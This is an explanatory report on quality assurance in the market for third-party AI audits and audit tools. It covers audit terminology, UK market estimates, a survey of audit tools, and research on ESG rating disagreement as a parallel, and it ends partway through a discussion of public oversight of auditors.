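# Quality assurance in the market for third-party AI audit tools

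## What AI auditors and audit tools sell, and who buys them

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a finding. A bank might commission one for the software that scores its loan applicants, or the company that sells the software might commission one to show to the bank. Some firms in this market sell the work of human auditors, some sell audit tools, and many sell both. Audit tools are software, test suites or scoring methods that produce some or all of an audit's evidence or results.

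Academics, journalists and campaigners carried out the early audits of AI systems, including facial recognition and criminal risk scores, and some of that work led to changes in the systems (Ojewale, Steed et al., *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, 2024). In a commercial audit, the company being audited typically invites and pays the auditor. New laws and voluntary pledges have increased demand for audits, but few checks exist on the quality of auditors and their tools. Investors have had a similar problem with ESG ratings, the scores that private firms give companies for environmental, social and governance performance.

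### The terms

AI assurance includes audits and all other services meant to give other people justified confidence in an AI system. In practice, people don't always distinguish the two terms, and the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, remarks that people may also know assurance as "AI auditing and assessment". An evaluation is narrower. It measures what a system does, for instance by asking a chatbot a thousand questions and counting the wrong answers. An audit compares such a measurement with a criterion and reaches a verdict.

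Certification is a statement by an outside body that a system, organisation or person meets a standard. Accreditation is a formal check that the certifier or testing body is competent and impartial. For example, a certification body inspects a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and in Britain the national accreditation service, UKAS, inspects the certification body. UKAS was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers when the UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in 2025.

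A third party is an assessor that neither develops nor uses the system, though the developer may pay it.

Audits also differ in what they examine, so "independently audited" could refer to a model, a deployed application or an organisation's processes. A model audit tests the trained system by itself. An application audit tests one product with its own data and users, since the same model may be used in both a shop's chatbot and a hospital's triage software. A process audit covers documents, responsibilities and risk procedures, and the auditor may never run the system. A company can pass a process audit and still release a bad product, and a model that does well when tested by itself can fail in a hospital.

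### One audit from start to finish

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might hire an audit firm to check whether the software treats men and women alike.

The auditor and the client first agree on which version of the software, which jobs, which groups of people and which harms the audit will cover. This scope can greatly affect the result. One common measure, the impact ratio, is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose the software picks half of the 200 men and half of the 200 women who apply for warehouse jobs, but 20 of the 100 men and only 10 of the 100 women who apply for engineering jobs. The impact ratio for engineering is 0.5. If the two jobs are pooled, the software has picked 110 of 300 women and 120 of 300 men, a ratio of about 0.92. Both ratios are correct, but an auditor asked to audit "the product as a whole" will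 report the second.

The criteria for an audit can come from a law, a published standard, the client's own policy or the auditor's own method, and may or may not include a pass mark. One civil-society auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that the right metrics remain unclear even where a legal benchmark exists: "What are we auditing for?" They also cite *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 152 practitioners. In that survey, 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the audit as a whole, so most were choosing their own procedure.

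The client decides what the auditor may see. The UK government describes a range from "white box" access to the system's inner workings down to a set of relevant documents. Armilla's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, written by a vendor with an interest in the answer, lists developers' worries about handing over models, weights and documentation among the factors that slow demand. Auditors interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues said that operators often omitted key details or gave them only in part, including how they had sampled the data and which version of the model was in use.

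Then the auditor runs the tests. A tool can compute an impact ratio from a file of past decisions in seconds, but someone has to find out what the columns in the file mean. One government auditor in the same interviews put that kind of work at 90% of the job. An auditor testing by hand might submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. For every test, the auditor has to choose real or invented records, a sample size and the tool's settings. The same government auditor pointed out that a tester can vary every input and still produce combinations that no real user would present.

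Somebody has to turn the numbers into a finding by deciding, for example, whether 0.92 counts as equal treatment and whether the gap in engineering is a defect or a minor detail. Some tools print a "pass" beside the score, in which case the vendor made the judgement when it set the threshold.

Unless the law requires otherwise, the contract determines who may read the report, whether the client sees a draft, and whether the client can fix faults and be retested before the final version. Outsiders usually get only a website badge, a certificate or a short summary. New York City requires a published summary for its bias audits of automated hiring tools. Gerchick et al. (2025) examined these audits and note that even some of the auditors who conduct them have argued that they fall short of a holistic evaluation.

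### Suppliers and buyers

The fullest official count of suppliers is from the UK. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance goods or services there. Of these, 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms that also sell other things, only 84 were assurance specialists, and 33 were companies that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house. The developers count as third parties only when they check another firm's system. DSIT suggests that they are the largest group because they already have inside knowledge of models that an outside firm has to ask for.

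The specialists are mostly small. Some run software platforms that monitor a client's models or track the rules that apply to them. Others test systems, including by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Accountancy firms have familiar brands and long experience of auditing accounts, but they have been cautious about what they will vouch for. In the Financial Times' *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products* (2025), an executive at one of the four largest said that none of them was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model, because models keep changing and do not always react the same way to the same scenario. The newspaper also found that some "assurance" on sale amounted to light-touch advice.

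Certification and standards bodies have expanded from product testing into AI auditing. The British Standards Institution, for example, examines clients' algorithms, models and datasets, and uses an ISO/IEC standard on bias to keep its measurements consistent. Non-profit evaluators, universities and newsrooms also audit AI systems, often from the outside. DSIT left non-profits out of its count because they do not sell commercial services.

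A developer wants something it can show to customers. A deployer, meaning a company that uses AI in its own business, wants to know whether the product works on its own cases, which may require a different audit. Corporate customers can demand evidence from vendors before signing a contract, much as they already demand SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant describes a service company's data security controls. An insurer needs to estimate the likely loss before it can price a policy. Public bodies also buy AI and have to justify their choice.

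DSIT found that the specialists' main customers were in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where firms had routines for checking risks long before AI. Most buyers wanted to protect their reputations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that published *Going pro?* (2025) on AI assurance as a profession, also sees commercial motives. It argues, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, that assurance can win customers' trust and signal to investors that a company has reduced the risk of an expensive failure.

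In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, nearly all were familiar with risk assessments (98%) and compliance audits (94%), which most large companies already knew from other fields. Only 62% were familiar with bias audits and 35% with red teaming. Demand is uneven even in defence and security, where the stakes are highest. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) reports that a range of factors hold back both supply and demand in that sector.

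### How big the market is

DSIT estimated that the 524 firms' assurance work generated £1.01 billion in gross value added and employed 12,572 people. The 84 specialists accounted for £0.36 billion of that value. Gross value added is the value of what a firm produces minus the cost of what it buys in, so it is smaller than revenue. *Where are we now with AI assurance* (2025), from the accountants' institute ICAEW, mistakenly gives the £1 billion as revenue. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the gross value added of the whole British AI sector at £11.8 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times the figure for assurance, though different consultancies made the two estimates and may have drawn the boundaries differently.

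The £1 billion headline figure covers consulting, training and technical tools as well as audits, and it includes work done by developers. The UK government concedes that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. Its roadmap also mentions 161 "UK-based assurance firms" alongside the 524, but doesn't explain how the two counts relate. These documents give no official figure for independent audits alone, which must be worth well under £1 billion.

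British officials have given two forecasts for the UK's AI assurance market in 2035, £6.53 billion and £18.8 billion, which rest on different assumptions. The lower one comes from Frontier Economics, the consultants DSIT hired. Their report, *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of today's barriers persist. The minister's foreword to DSIT's report confusingly presents the same figure as what could happen "if action is taken". The higher forecast appears in the foreword to the 2025 roadmap and is conditional on addressing the barriers to widespread AI adoption. From a base of £1.01 billion in 2024, the lower forecast implies growth of about 18.5% a year and the higher one about 30%. The UK government shows no working for the £18.8 billion, which is better read as the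 size of the market if Britain used far more AI, rather than as a correction to the earlier estimate.

Comparable official totals for other countries are hard to find for any year. DSIT reports that the British market is larger relative to the economy than the American, German and French ones, but gives no totals for them. The American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, so the American market could be several times larger than the British one and still be smaller relative to the economy.

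### What the tools cover

Auditors can choose from a large number of tools, many of them free. Starting in August 2022, Ojewale and colleagues gathered 148 tools from academic audits, news articles, government reports, law firms' papers and existing lists, and sorted them into rough categories. They then searched Google and GitHub, the software-sharing site, for more tools in categories that seemed to have few examples, and stopped when they found no new kinds. These searches added 181 tools, and updates up to September 2023 added another 61, for a total of 390. The researchers also interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop abstract based on the same research, gives a later count of over 400 tools.

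The researchers sorted the tools by the audit stage they serve. The counts below add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage.

| Stage | Tools | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | 43 | Incident databases, bug bounties, lists of systems in use |
| Standards identification and management | 184 | Statements of principle, checklists, documentation templates |
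| Transparency infrastructure | 12 | Controlled access to models and data, hosted by the operator |
| Data collection | 42 | Web scrapers, data donated by users, simulated accounts |
| Performance analysis | 116 | Tests of accuracy, explainability and fairness |
| Audit communication | 2 | Software for visualising datasets |
| Advocacy | 13 | Legal search, organising, help for affected people |

The two categories with many tools, standards and performance, are less useful than their numbers suggest. Of the standards tools, 75 were statements of principle or similar documents, and only 8% of the category included any code or data. The performance tools mostly dealt with accuracy, explainability and a narrow set of fairness definitions, and only two were for qualitative analysis. Practitioners complained most about getting data, but the researchers found only a dozen tools for controlled access,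 three-quarters of them built by for-profit companies. They found no tool designed for cleaning and managing audit data, and no registry where auditors could file their reports for others to compare.

The survey covers only tools that were publicly listed, in English, up to September 2023. Nearly 78% of them were open source, a share that would surely be lower if it included the software that audit firms keep private. The survey also misses three years of new products. Its evidence on gaps is therefore stronger for free tools than for the commercial ones that paying clients are likely to encounter.

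Having a tool for a stage does not mean that the tool works. One start-up auditor told Ojewale and colleagues of doubts about whether some popular methods were valid. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of such tools. It found that most evaluations tested whether people could use the tool, but few tested whether it changed how anyone built AI. British officials often quote a World Privacy Forum finding that 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mention, recommend or incorporate problematic metrics. That study covered tools used by governments, so the percentage does not directly apply to commercial audit software.

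### Why buyers cannot see quality

A company choosing an audit has little information to judge it by. The UK government says the quality of goods and services in this market is "currently unclear". Technical standards are still in development. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but their quality is difficult to judge, and in September 2025 no UKAS-accredited organisation issued one. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) call the whole audit ecosystem "muddled and imprecise" in *AI auditing*. Two firms can quote for a "bias audit" but plan to do quite different amounts of work.

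Audits are what economists call credence goods, which means the buyer cannot judge their quality even after paying, as with a mechanic's assurance that the brakes are fine. With most other services, the customer can judge the quality afterwards and avoid a bad provider next time. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 companies each have a system audited, and 10 of the systems have a serious defect. A careful auditor finds nine of the ten and passes 91 systems, one of them defective. A careless auditor finds three and passes 97, seven of them defective. Anyone who could follow all the systems for some years would see the difference, but each client sees only one report. That report is very probably clean whichever auditor wrote it, and most clean reports from either auditor are correct.

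The quality of an audit is harder to judge because a defect may take years to do visible harm. By then the developer has changed the model, so the auditor can fairly say that the fault came later. Confidential reports also prevent buyers from pooling what they know. Even the auditor may not know how good the audit was if the client withheld data that would have exposed the problem. Developers therefore know more than auditors, and auditors know more than buyers. Frontier Economics lists such information asymmetries first among the barriers to the market.

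People further removed from the contract see even less of the audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues warn that without a clear understanding of audit practice, outsiders will find it hard to verify even that a product has been audited. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they judged whether to trust a technology by brand familiarity, word of mouth and certification marks. As long as nobody can tell careful auditors from careless ones, a certification mark is worth the same to its holder whichever kind awarded it. Careful auditors will therefore struggle to charge for the extra hours they spend.

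## How far ESG ratings disagree, and why

AI auditors are hard to compare because a client usually sees only one report on its system. Researchers can compare ESG ratings more easily because several providers score the same companies every year and sell the scores to many customers.

### What goes into an ESG rating

To rate a company, a provider first collects indicators, such as the company's carbon emissions, its staff turnover and whether it has a code of conduct. The data come from company reports, questionnaires, public records and the media, and providers often fill gaps with estimates. The provider then turns each indicator into a number, gives it a weight, and combines the results into an overall score or letter grade.

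Providers don't all rate the same thing. *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products*, a staff paper from the International Capital Market Association (Pfaff and Utermarck, 2026), reports that ratings typically cover the ESG risks to a company's own finances, and that only some providers also consider the company's effects on people and the environment. An oil company that manages its legal risks well could therefore get a good rating from one provider and a bad one from another.

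The main users of ESG ratings are pension funds, insurers, asset managers and banks, which use them to meet their investment mandates, raise concerns with companies and analyse risk. The 14 large investors that Pfaff and Utermarck surveyed subscribed to about six providers each. Investors usually pay for ESG ratings, whereas the company being assessed usually pays for a credit rating, as it does for most commercial AI audits.

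### Six raters and 924 companies

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) was the first study to compare several ESG ratings using all of the underlying indicators. It used data from KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI, and compared their 2014 ratings of the 924 companies that all six covered. Because the raters use different scales, the researchers rescaled each set of ratings to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

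The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54 across the 15 pairs of raters and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two raters' scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean that one rater's score doesn't help predict the other's. Agreement was weakest on governance (an average correlation of 0.30), followed by social matters (0.42) and the environment (0.53). Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of raters, was 0.55. Researchers generally want at least 0.667 before they draw even tentative conclusions from such scores.

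The corresponding correlation for credit ratings is about 0.99. Berg and colleagues calculated this figure, for illustration, by converting the letter grades in a 1998 study to whole numbers. The comparison is a little unfair to ESG raters, because credit raters all try to predict the same event, a default, and can later check whether it happened.

A correlation of 0.54 still allows raters to differ greatly on a single company. Other raters scored some of the companies in Sustainalytics' top 10% below average. In an earlier version of the study, *Aggregate Confusion* (2020), only 15 companies were in the top fifth of all six ratings, although each rater's top fifth contained about 184. The raters agreed closely about Heineken and Apple but disagreed widely about Intel and AT&T, and neither industry nor region explained the difference.

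### Splitting a disagreement into three parts

Two ratings can differ because the raters look at different things (scope), measure the same thing differently (measurement) or give it different importance (weight). To separate these causes, Berg and colleagues sorted the six raters' 709 indicators into a common set of 64 categories, such as water, taxes and labour practices. They created a category whenever at least two raters had an indicator for the same attribute. A rater's category score is the average of its indicators in that category.

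The raters' formulas were not fully known, so the researchers estimated them. For each rater, they ran a regression to find the category weights that best reproduced its overall ratings, and ruled out negative weights. The estimated formulas explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the real ratings. An ESG rating is therefore, to a good approximation, a weighted sum of its category scores.

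The gap between rater A and rater B then has three parts:

- **Scope:** A's weighted scores on the categories that only A uses, minus B's weighted scores on the categories that only B uses.
- **Measurement:** A's score minus B's score on each shared category, multiplied by a common weight and added up.
- **Weight:** whatever remains of the gap on the shared categories. This equals A's scores times the difference between A's weights and the common weights, minus the same calculation for B.

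The common weights come from a single regression on both raters' data together.

Take an invented paper manufacturer. Scores are in standard deviations, so +1.0 is well above average.

| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | +1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Labour practices | +0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Taxes | +1.0 | 0.2 | not covered | – |
| Lobbying | not covered | – | −1.0 | 0.2 |

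Rater A gives the company a rating of 0.75 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.10, and rater B gives it −0.15 − 0.25 − 0.20 = −0.60. The gap of 1.70 is enough to make the company a leader for A and a laggard for B.

Taxes add 0.20 to A's rating and lobbying takes 0.20 from B's, so scope accounts for 0.40 of the gap. The raters are 2.0 apart on water and 1.0 apart on labour practices. Assuming a common weight of 0.4 for each of these shared categories, measurement accounts for (2.0 × 0.4) + (1.0 × 0.4) = 1.20. The remaining 0.10 is due to weight, so A and B would close almost none of the gap by agreeing on whether water matters more than labour.

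The 2020 version uses the mining company Barrick Gold as an example. Refinitiv's rating was 0.52 and KLD's was −1.10. The gap between the two estimated formulas was 1.60, of which 0.41 came from scope, 0.77 from measurement and 0.42 from weight. The raters' different views of executive pay alone produced about a third of the overall gap.

Across all the companies and pairs of raters, Berg and colleagues attributed 56% of the variance in the gaps between ratings to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. The small share for weight is surprising, because the raters had very different priorities. KLD's three most important categories were climate risk management, product safety and remuneration, while those of Moody's were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices.

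### How firm the split is

When the researchers replaced their own categories with 26 from an accounting standards body, measurement's share of the disagreement rose to 60%. Measurement was also the largest source in 2017 data, which did not include KLD. With a different statistical method, however, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight remained minor under both methods, but in the paper's 2020 version, differences in weight moved the average rating by 0.34 standard deviations, compared with 0.54 for measurement. Weight can therefore matter a good deal for one company even though it explains little of the overall pattern.

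The 38% for scope depends heavily on MSCI. In the ten pairs of raters that exclude MSCI, the averages are 67% for measurement, 23% for scope and 10% for weight. MSCI has "exposure scores", which indicate how relevant an issue is to a particular company, and no other rater in the sample has an equivalent. The researchers counted these scores as scope, although they note that the scores essentially work as company-specific weights.

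The boundary between scope and measurement also depends on how broad the categories are. If the researchers had treated only identical indicators as shared, all of the divergence would have counted as scope. With broad categories, two accurate measurements can count as a measurement disagreement, as when one rater judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. The 56% is therefore not an error rate for ESG ratings.

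Some of the disagreement is surely error, though. Public records show whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people, yet the correlation between raters on this was only 0.59. The correlation was 0.92 for membership of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary corporate responsibility scheme with a public list of members. For lobbying, one pair of raters had a negative correlation, meaning that companies that scored well with one tended to score badly with the other.

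More recent work also finds disagreement but does little to update these percentages. Onuki and Dovidat's master's thesis, *ESG Rating Divergence and their Predictive Power for Carbon Emissions* (2025), found significant divergence in the ratings of 478 large European companies. In March 2026, Pfaff and Utermarck described correlations between providers as typically low, but they cite *Aggregate Confusion* for the divergence. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) looks at another possible cause, the group of companies with which a rater compares each firm. The 56/38/6 split describes ratings from 2014, and at least some raters have since changed their methods, so the finding that measurement matters more than weight is safer to rely on than the exact shares.

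### The rater effect

Measurement differences are partly systematic. Berg and colleagues found that a company that scored high with a rater in one category was likely to score high with the same rater in others. They call this the rater effect. Psychologists know it as the halo effect, as when a teacher who likes a pupil's essays marks the pupil's arithmetic generously.

A company may score well in many categories because it is good at many things or because a rater has a high opinion of it overall. The researchers used regressions to separate these explanations. The company's identity alone explained 22% of the variation in category scores, and adding each rater's general opinion of each company raised this to 38%. After the researchers allowed for each company's strengths and weaknesses in particular categories, the rater's general opinion still added 15 percentage points to the variation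 explained.

The study doesn't establish the cause. Rating agencies may assign analysts to companies rather than to topics, so that one person's impression of a company influences all its scores. S&P Global suggested to the researchers that some raters make a good score impossible on any question a company leaves unanswered, and that a company that skips one question may skip many. Commercial incentives could also play a part, but the study didn't test for them.

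The rater effect may help explain why weights matter so little. If a rater gives a company similar scores in every category, changing the weights hardly changes the total. The rater effect also limits how much an investor gains from averaging several ratings. Averaging works best when errors are independent, but a rater with a mistaken general view of a company will make errors in the same direction in many categories.

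### Past ratings that changed

Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, found that Refinitiv's ratings also disagreed with its own earlier ratings for the same companies and years. They compared scores for 2011 to 2017 that they had downloaded in September 2018 with those they downloaded in September 2020.

The median overall score was 18% lower in the second download, and the median environmental score 44% lower. Only 70% of the scores that had been in the top tenth remained in it. Refinitiv had announced a new method in April 2020 and applied it to past years as well as new ones. The new method gave indicators different weights in different industries. It also scored companies that didn't answer a yes-or-no question as zero instead of a neutral 0.5.

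Refinitiv's scores kept changing in smaller ways without an announcement. Between two downloads six weeks apart in early 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed, although at least 98% of the companies in the top tenth stayed there. Only 6% of companies had any change in their raw data. The scores are percentile ranks, so a correction to one company's data can slightly shift other companies' scores, which may explain some of the changes.

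The revisions changed what investors would conclude from the data. In the original scores, companies with better environmental and social ratings did not have higher stock returns afterwards. In the rewritten scores, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with annual returns 0.94 percentage points higher. An investor who tested a strategy on the rewritten scores would have seen a profit that nobody could have made using the scores available at the time.

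Berg, Fabisik and Sautner argue that Refinitiv had a motive to rewrite its scores, since investors prefer ratings that predict returns. They found that companies with higher returns in a given year tended to get better environmental and social scores for that year in the rewrite. This evidence is suggestive at best. The new rule on unanswered questions favoured companies that disclose more, and the regressions didn't control for disclosure, so the pattern may have arisen because those companies had higher returns. A Refinitiv spokesperson rejected the study's allegations, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*. The changes are much better documented than the motive. In January 2021 Refinitiv began to sell a separate subscription to past scores as they originally stood.

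### Whether disagreement is useful

Many people in the industry don't regard low correlations as a fault. If one provider rates financial risk and another rates harm to the environment, their scores should differ, and an investor can buy whichever is relevant or both. Using several providers also protects an investor if one of them withdraws a product. But over half of the investors in Pfaff and Utermarck's small survey supported making the providers' methods more similar.

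The researchers who measured the disagreement oppose forcing raters to agree more closely. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that standard ratings would entrench an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and remove the incentive to improve it. They also argue that no single set of weights could be correct, because people disagree about whether, say, climate change matters more than discrimination. They would standardise what companies disclose, but not the ratings.

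This argument about values is strong, but it mostly justifies differences in scope and weight. The same article estimates that noise makes up more than 60% of a rating. The researchers predicted one provider's scores from other providers' scores and treated the predictable part as signal. If all the raters repeat the same false claim from a company's annual report, this method will count it as signal too. The researchers also found that removing the noise strengthened the link between ratings and stock returns. Refinitiv's rewritten scores may therefore have a less suspicious explanation, since a better method would also strengthen that link.

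In *The Market for ESG Ratings* (2026), Azarmsa and Shapiro use a mathematical model to show that disagreement can be greatest when ratings are most informative. Their model has two raters and one investor, who pays for the ratings and cares about two unrelated categories, such as pollution and labour practices. A project is either good or bad in each category. Each rater chooses how to divide its effort between the categories and truthfully reports a separate score for each. More effort makes a rater more likely to recognise good performance, and a bad performer never gets a high score.

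Suppose one rater studies only pollution, the other studies only labour practices, and the two categories are unrelated. The raters' scores are then uncorrelated, but the investor gets the best available information on both categories. If both raters cover both categories, their scores agree more, but they duplicate work and the investor learns less.

Competition can still push raters towards the worse outcome. If an investor needs good news on both categories before investing, a specialist's rating, such as a pollution score, is worthless without the other rater's. This weakens the specialist's position when setting a fee. Covering both categories is safer, and in the model both raters do so when the investor cares most about ESG performance.

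The model proves that a low correlation alone does not show that a ratings market has failed. A low correlation is not necessarily a good sign either, because two raters who chose their scores at random would also disagree. Azarmsa and Shapiro accept this, and say that the reasons for disagreement are more informative than the disagreement itself. They suggest that the 38% of divergence due to scope could reflect useful specialisation.

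The real data only partly support that suggestion. Leaving out MSCI reduces scope's share to 23%. The six raters were also generalists and had ten categories in common, including water, energy and supply chains. Specialisation can't explain their average correlations of 0.36 on water and 0.38 on energy, since each compares ratings within a single category. In an extension of the model, disagreement is also efficient when raters use different data on the same category, because the investor then has more evidence. This could apply to labour practices, but is unlikely to apply to whether one person holds two jobs on a board.

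The model also leaves out some problems that researchers have found in practice. It has no overall ratings, so it cannot represent disagreement about weights. Its raters score each category separately and honestly, whereas real raters' general opinions of a company affect the scores they give it in each category. Its investor sees both raters' scores for every category. Someone who has only a single overall grade from one provider gets none of the benefit of disagreement, and may not know that another provider would have given a different grade.

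## Four views on who should guarantee audit quality

Clients usually can't compare one AI audit with another, so they need some other reason to believe that the auditor did the job properly. People in and around this market disagree about who should provide it. Some expect buyers and insurers to work out which auditors are good. Others want auditors to form a profession with shared standards, as accountants did. A third group wants a public body to license and inspect auditors. Sceptics doubt that private audits will do much to protect the public, and would rather strengthen regulators, independent researchers and the courts.

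The question became more pressing in September 2026. California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September. Later that month, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) described talks among the leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test advanced models. Then, on 29 September, the White House released an accord calling on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators.

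### Leave it to buyers and insurers

One argument for relying on the market is that companies that lose money when an AI system fails have a strong reason to find out which auditors they can trust. For example, a hospital that buys bad triage software may face lawsuits, and its insurer may have to pay for them. The hospital and the insurer can both start vetting auditors before a legislature defines a good audit.

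Insurers matter most to this argument because they can see differences in audit quality that a single client can't. In the earlier example, one of the 91 systems that the careful auditor passed was defective, compared with seven of the 97 that the careless auditor passed. If every defective system led to a $1 million claim, an insurer should expect to pay about $11,000 per system passed by the careful auditor and about $72,000 per system passed by the careless one. An insurer that covered many clients of both auditors would eventually notice the difference in claims. It could then offer the careful auditor's clients a discount of up to about $61,000 per system, which would let the auditor charge for its extra hours.

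Armilla, which sells AI liability insurance, argues that insurers that price AI risk accurately will charge less to companies that have sought independent assurance, which gives companies a financial reason to seek it. Armilla takes the idea from a report by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, which calls it an "incentive flywheel".

Product safety provides a precedent. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became UL, and shoppers still look for its mark on electrical goods. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from Fathom, an American organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, uses the UL mark on a toaster as an example of a signal that AI systems lack. It values the global testing, inspection and certification industry at over $400 billion, so companies will evidently pay for such signals.

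Large buyers of AI evaluations already rely on reputation. Fathom reports that when a Fortune 100 company needs an evaluation, it calls a handful of recognised names. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that clients are also "stacking" evaluations, which means running several kinds of test on the same product. This gives them some of the protection investors get from subscribing to several ESG ratings.

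The other half of the case is an objection to early rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills, one setting criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) and the other creating a register of AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the association said that California would be setting up its own auditing and standards regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could add to regulatory fragmentation. If other states did the same, a company selling one hiring product in ten states might have to pay for ten audits under ten sets of rules, and buyers would learn little more from the tenth than from the first.

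Early rules could also lock in bad methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers of advanced AI, says that assessment methods are still evolving and assessors are few. If a law names today's tests, auditors will have to keep running them after better ones appear. A rule written for chatbots might require testing with a list of questions that have known answers. Such a rule would be of little use for AI agents that book travel or process insurance claims because, as Fathom points out, nobody can judge these agents one answer at a time. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related worry when he vetoed a broader AI bill in 2024, saying it would apply strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting.

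People who take this view would let standards mature before writing them into law and use contracts to create demand in the meantime. Armilla supports making insurance coverage or premiums depend partly on whether a company has had an independent assessment. It also wants governments to treat assessment as a material factor when they buy AI.

Few of them want to rely on the market alone, though. Armilla calls regulation the most direct way to increase demand, and says that methods for measuring AI risk are still maturing. Most insurance policies don't mention AI, so insurers can't yet have many claims to learn from. OpenAI supported both California laws, so the industry was not united against them. The Business Software Alliance objects to a state regime introduced at this stage, and a company could share that objection while wanting a federal regime. Fathom objects that reputation "doesn't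 scale". A regional hospital probably doesn't know whom to call, though a Fortune 100 company may.

### Build a profession

A client who can't judge an audit may still be able to check whether the auditor is qualified. Accountants have long worked this way, with exams, ethical codes and common rules for what a report must contain.

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) argues that AI auditors should adopt ISAE 3000 instead of inventing their own rules. Accountants use this international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. Shea Brown runs BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems and certifies AI auditors.

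ISAE 3000 would separate five roles in an audit of the hiring software described earlier. The developer is responsible for the software. A specialist firm might measure its selection rates. An employer or a regulator commissions the work, an independent practitioner gives an opinion, and the intended users rely on that opinion. One organisation can fill more than one role, but the practitioner must be independent of the developer.

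The practitioner can't give an opinion on a claim as vague as "the software is fair". The developer would have to claim something specific, for example that men's and women's selection rates stay within a stated tolerance. The criteria for checking the claim must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The practitioner also has to choose between two levels of confidence, called reasonable and limited assurance. Reasonable assurance leads to a positive opinion, for instance that the rates were within the tolerance, while limited assurance leads to a weaker statement that nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest otherwise. A customer who sees only the word "assured" on a website could easily confuse the two.

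Brown accepts that ISAE 3000 leaves the most difficult technical questions open. Accountants can usually test a company's accounts against established criteria, but AI auditors mostly have to write criteria for each job. Auditors also have not settled how many outputs to sample from a system that may respond differently each time. Few people are trained in both assurance and AI testing. Brown wants the field to concentrate on these problems rather than redesign the rules on independence and reporting, which would waste time and might produce weaker rules. Accountants have extended their methods before, to environmental audits, cybersecurity and sustainability reports.

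Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar case. Avani Desai heads Schellman, an established assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Desai objects that the White House accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. In one of Desai's examples, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on safety controls it helped to design.

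To prevent this, Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, and independent review of the work's quality. Reports should state what the assessor left out as well as what they found. Desai adds that audits need both people who understand how models fail and people who understand internal controls, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

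Someone also has to check the firms. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another compliance firm, told Fathom that there will always be "the perception of loss of impartiality" when clients pay their auditors, and proposed accreditation to address it. Brown told Fathom that accreditation would be the first thing to build, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate".

The UK government has taken up much of this programme. In its 2025 roadmap, it committed £11 million to an innovation fund and set up a consortium to lay the foundations of a profession, including a code of ethics and a skills framework. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is writing a code of conduct and developing a way to recognise training courses. ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, already offers a credential in AI auditing.

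Many of those making this case, including Schellman and BABL AI, would profit if customers insisted on accredited firms or certified staff. They may still be right, but a profession that controls who can enter it can also keep out competitors and raise prices. Desai recognises part of this problem and wants an assurance process that smaller developers can afford. The Ada Lovelace Institute has called for a profession that is "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies".

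### Put a public body over private auditors

The history of accountancy also supports the view that a profession can't police itself. As Fathom notes, investors had no standard way to verify companies' financial claims before the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934. Congress tightened the rules after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, whose auditors had approved their accounts. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and can punish the firms that audit listed companies.

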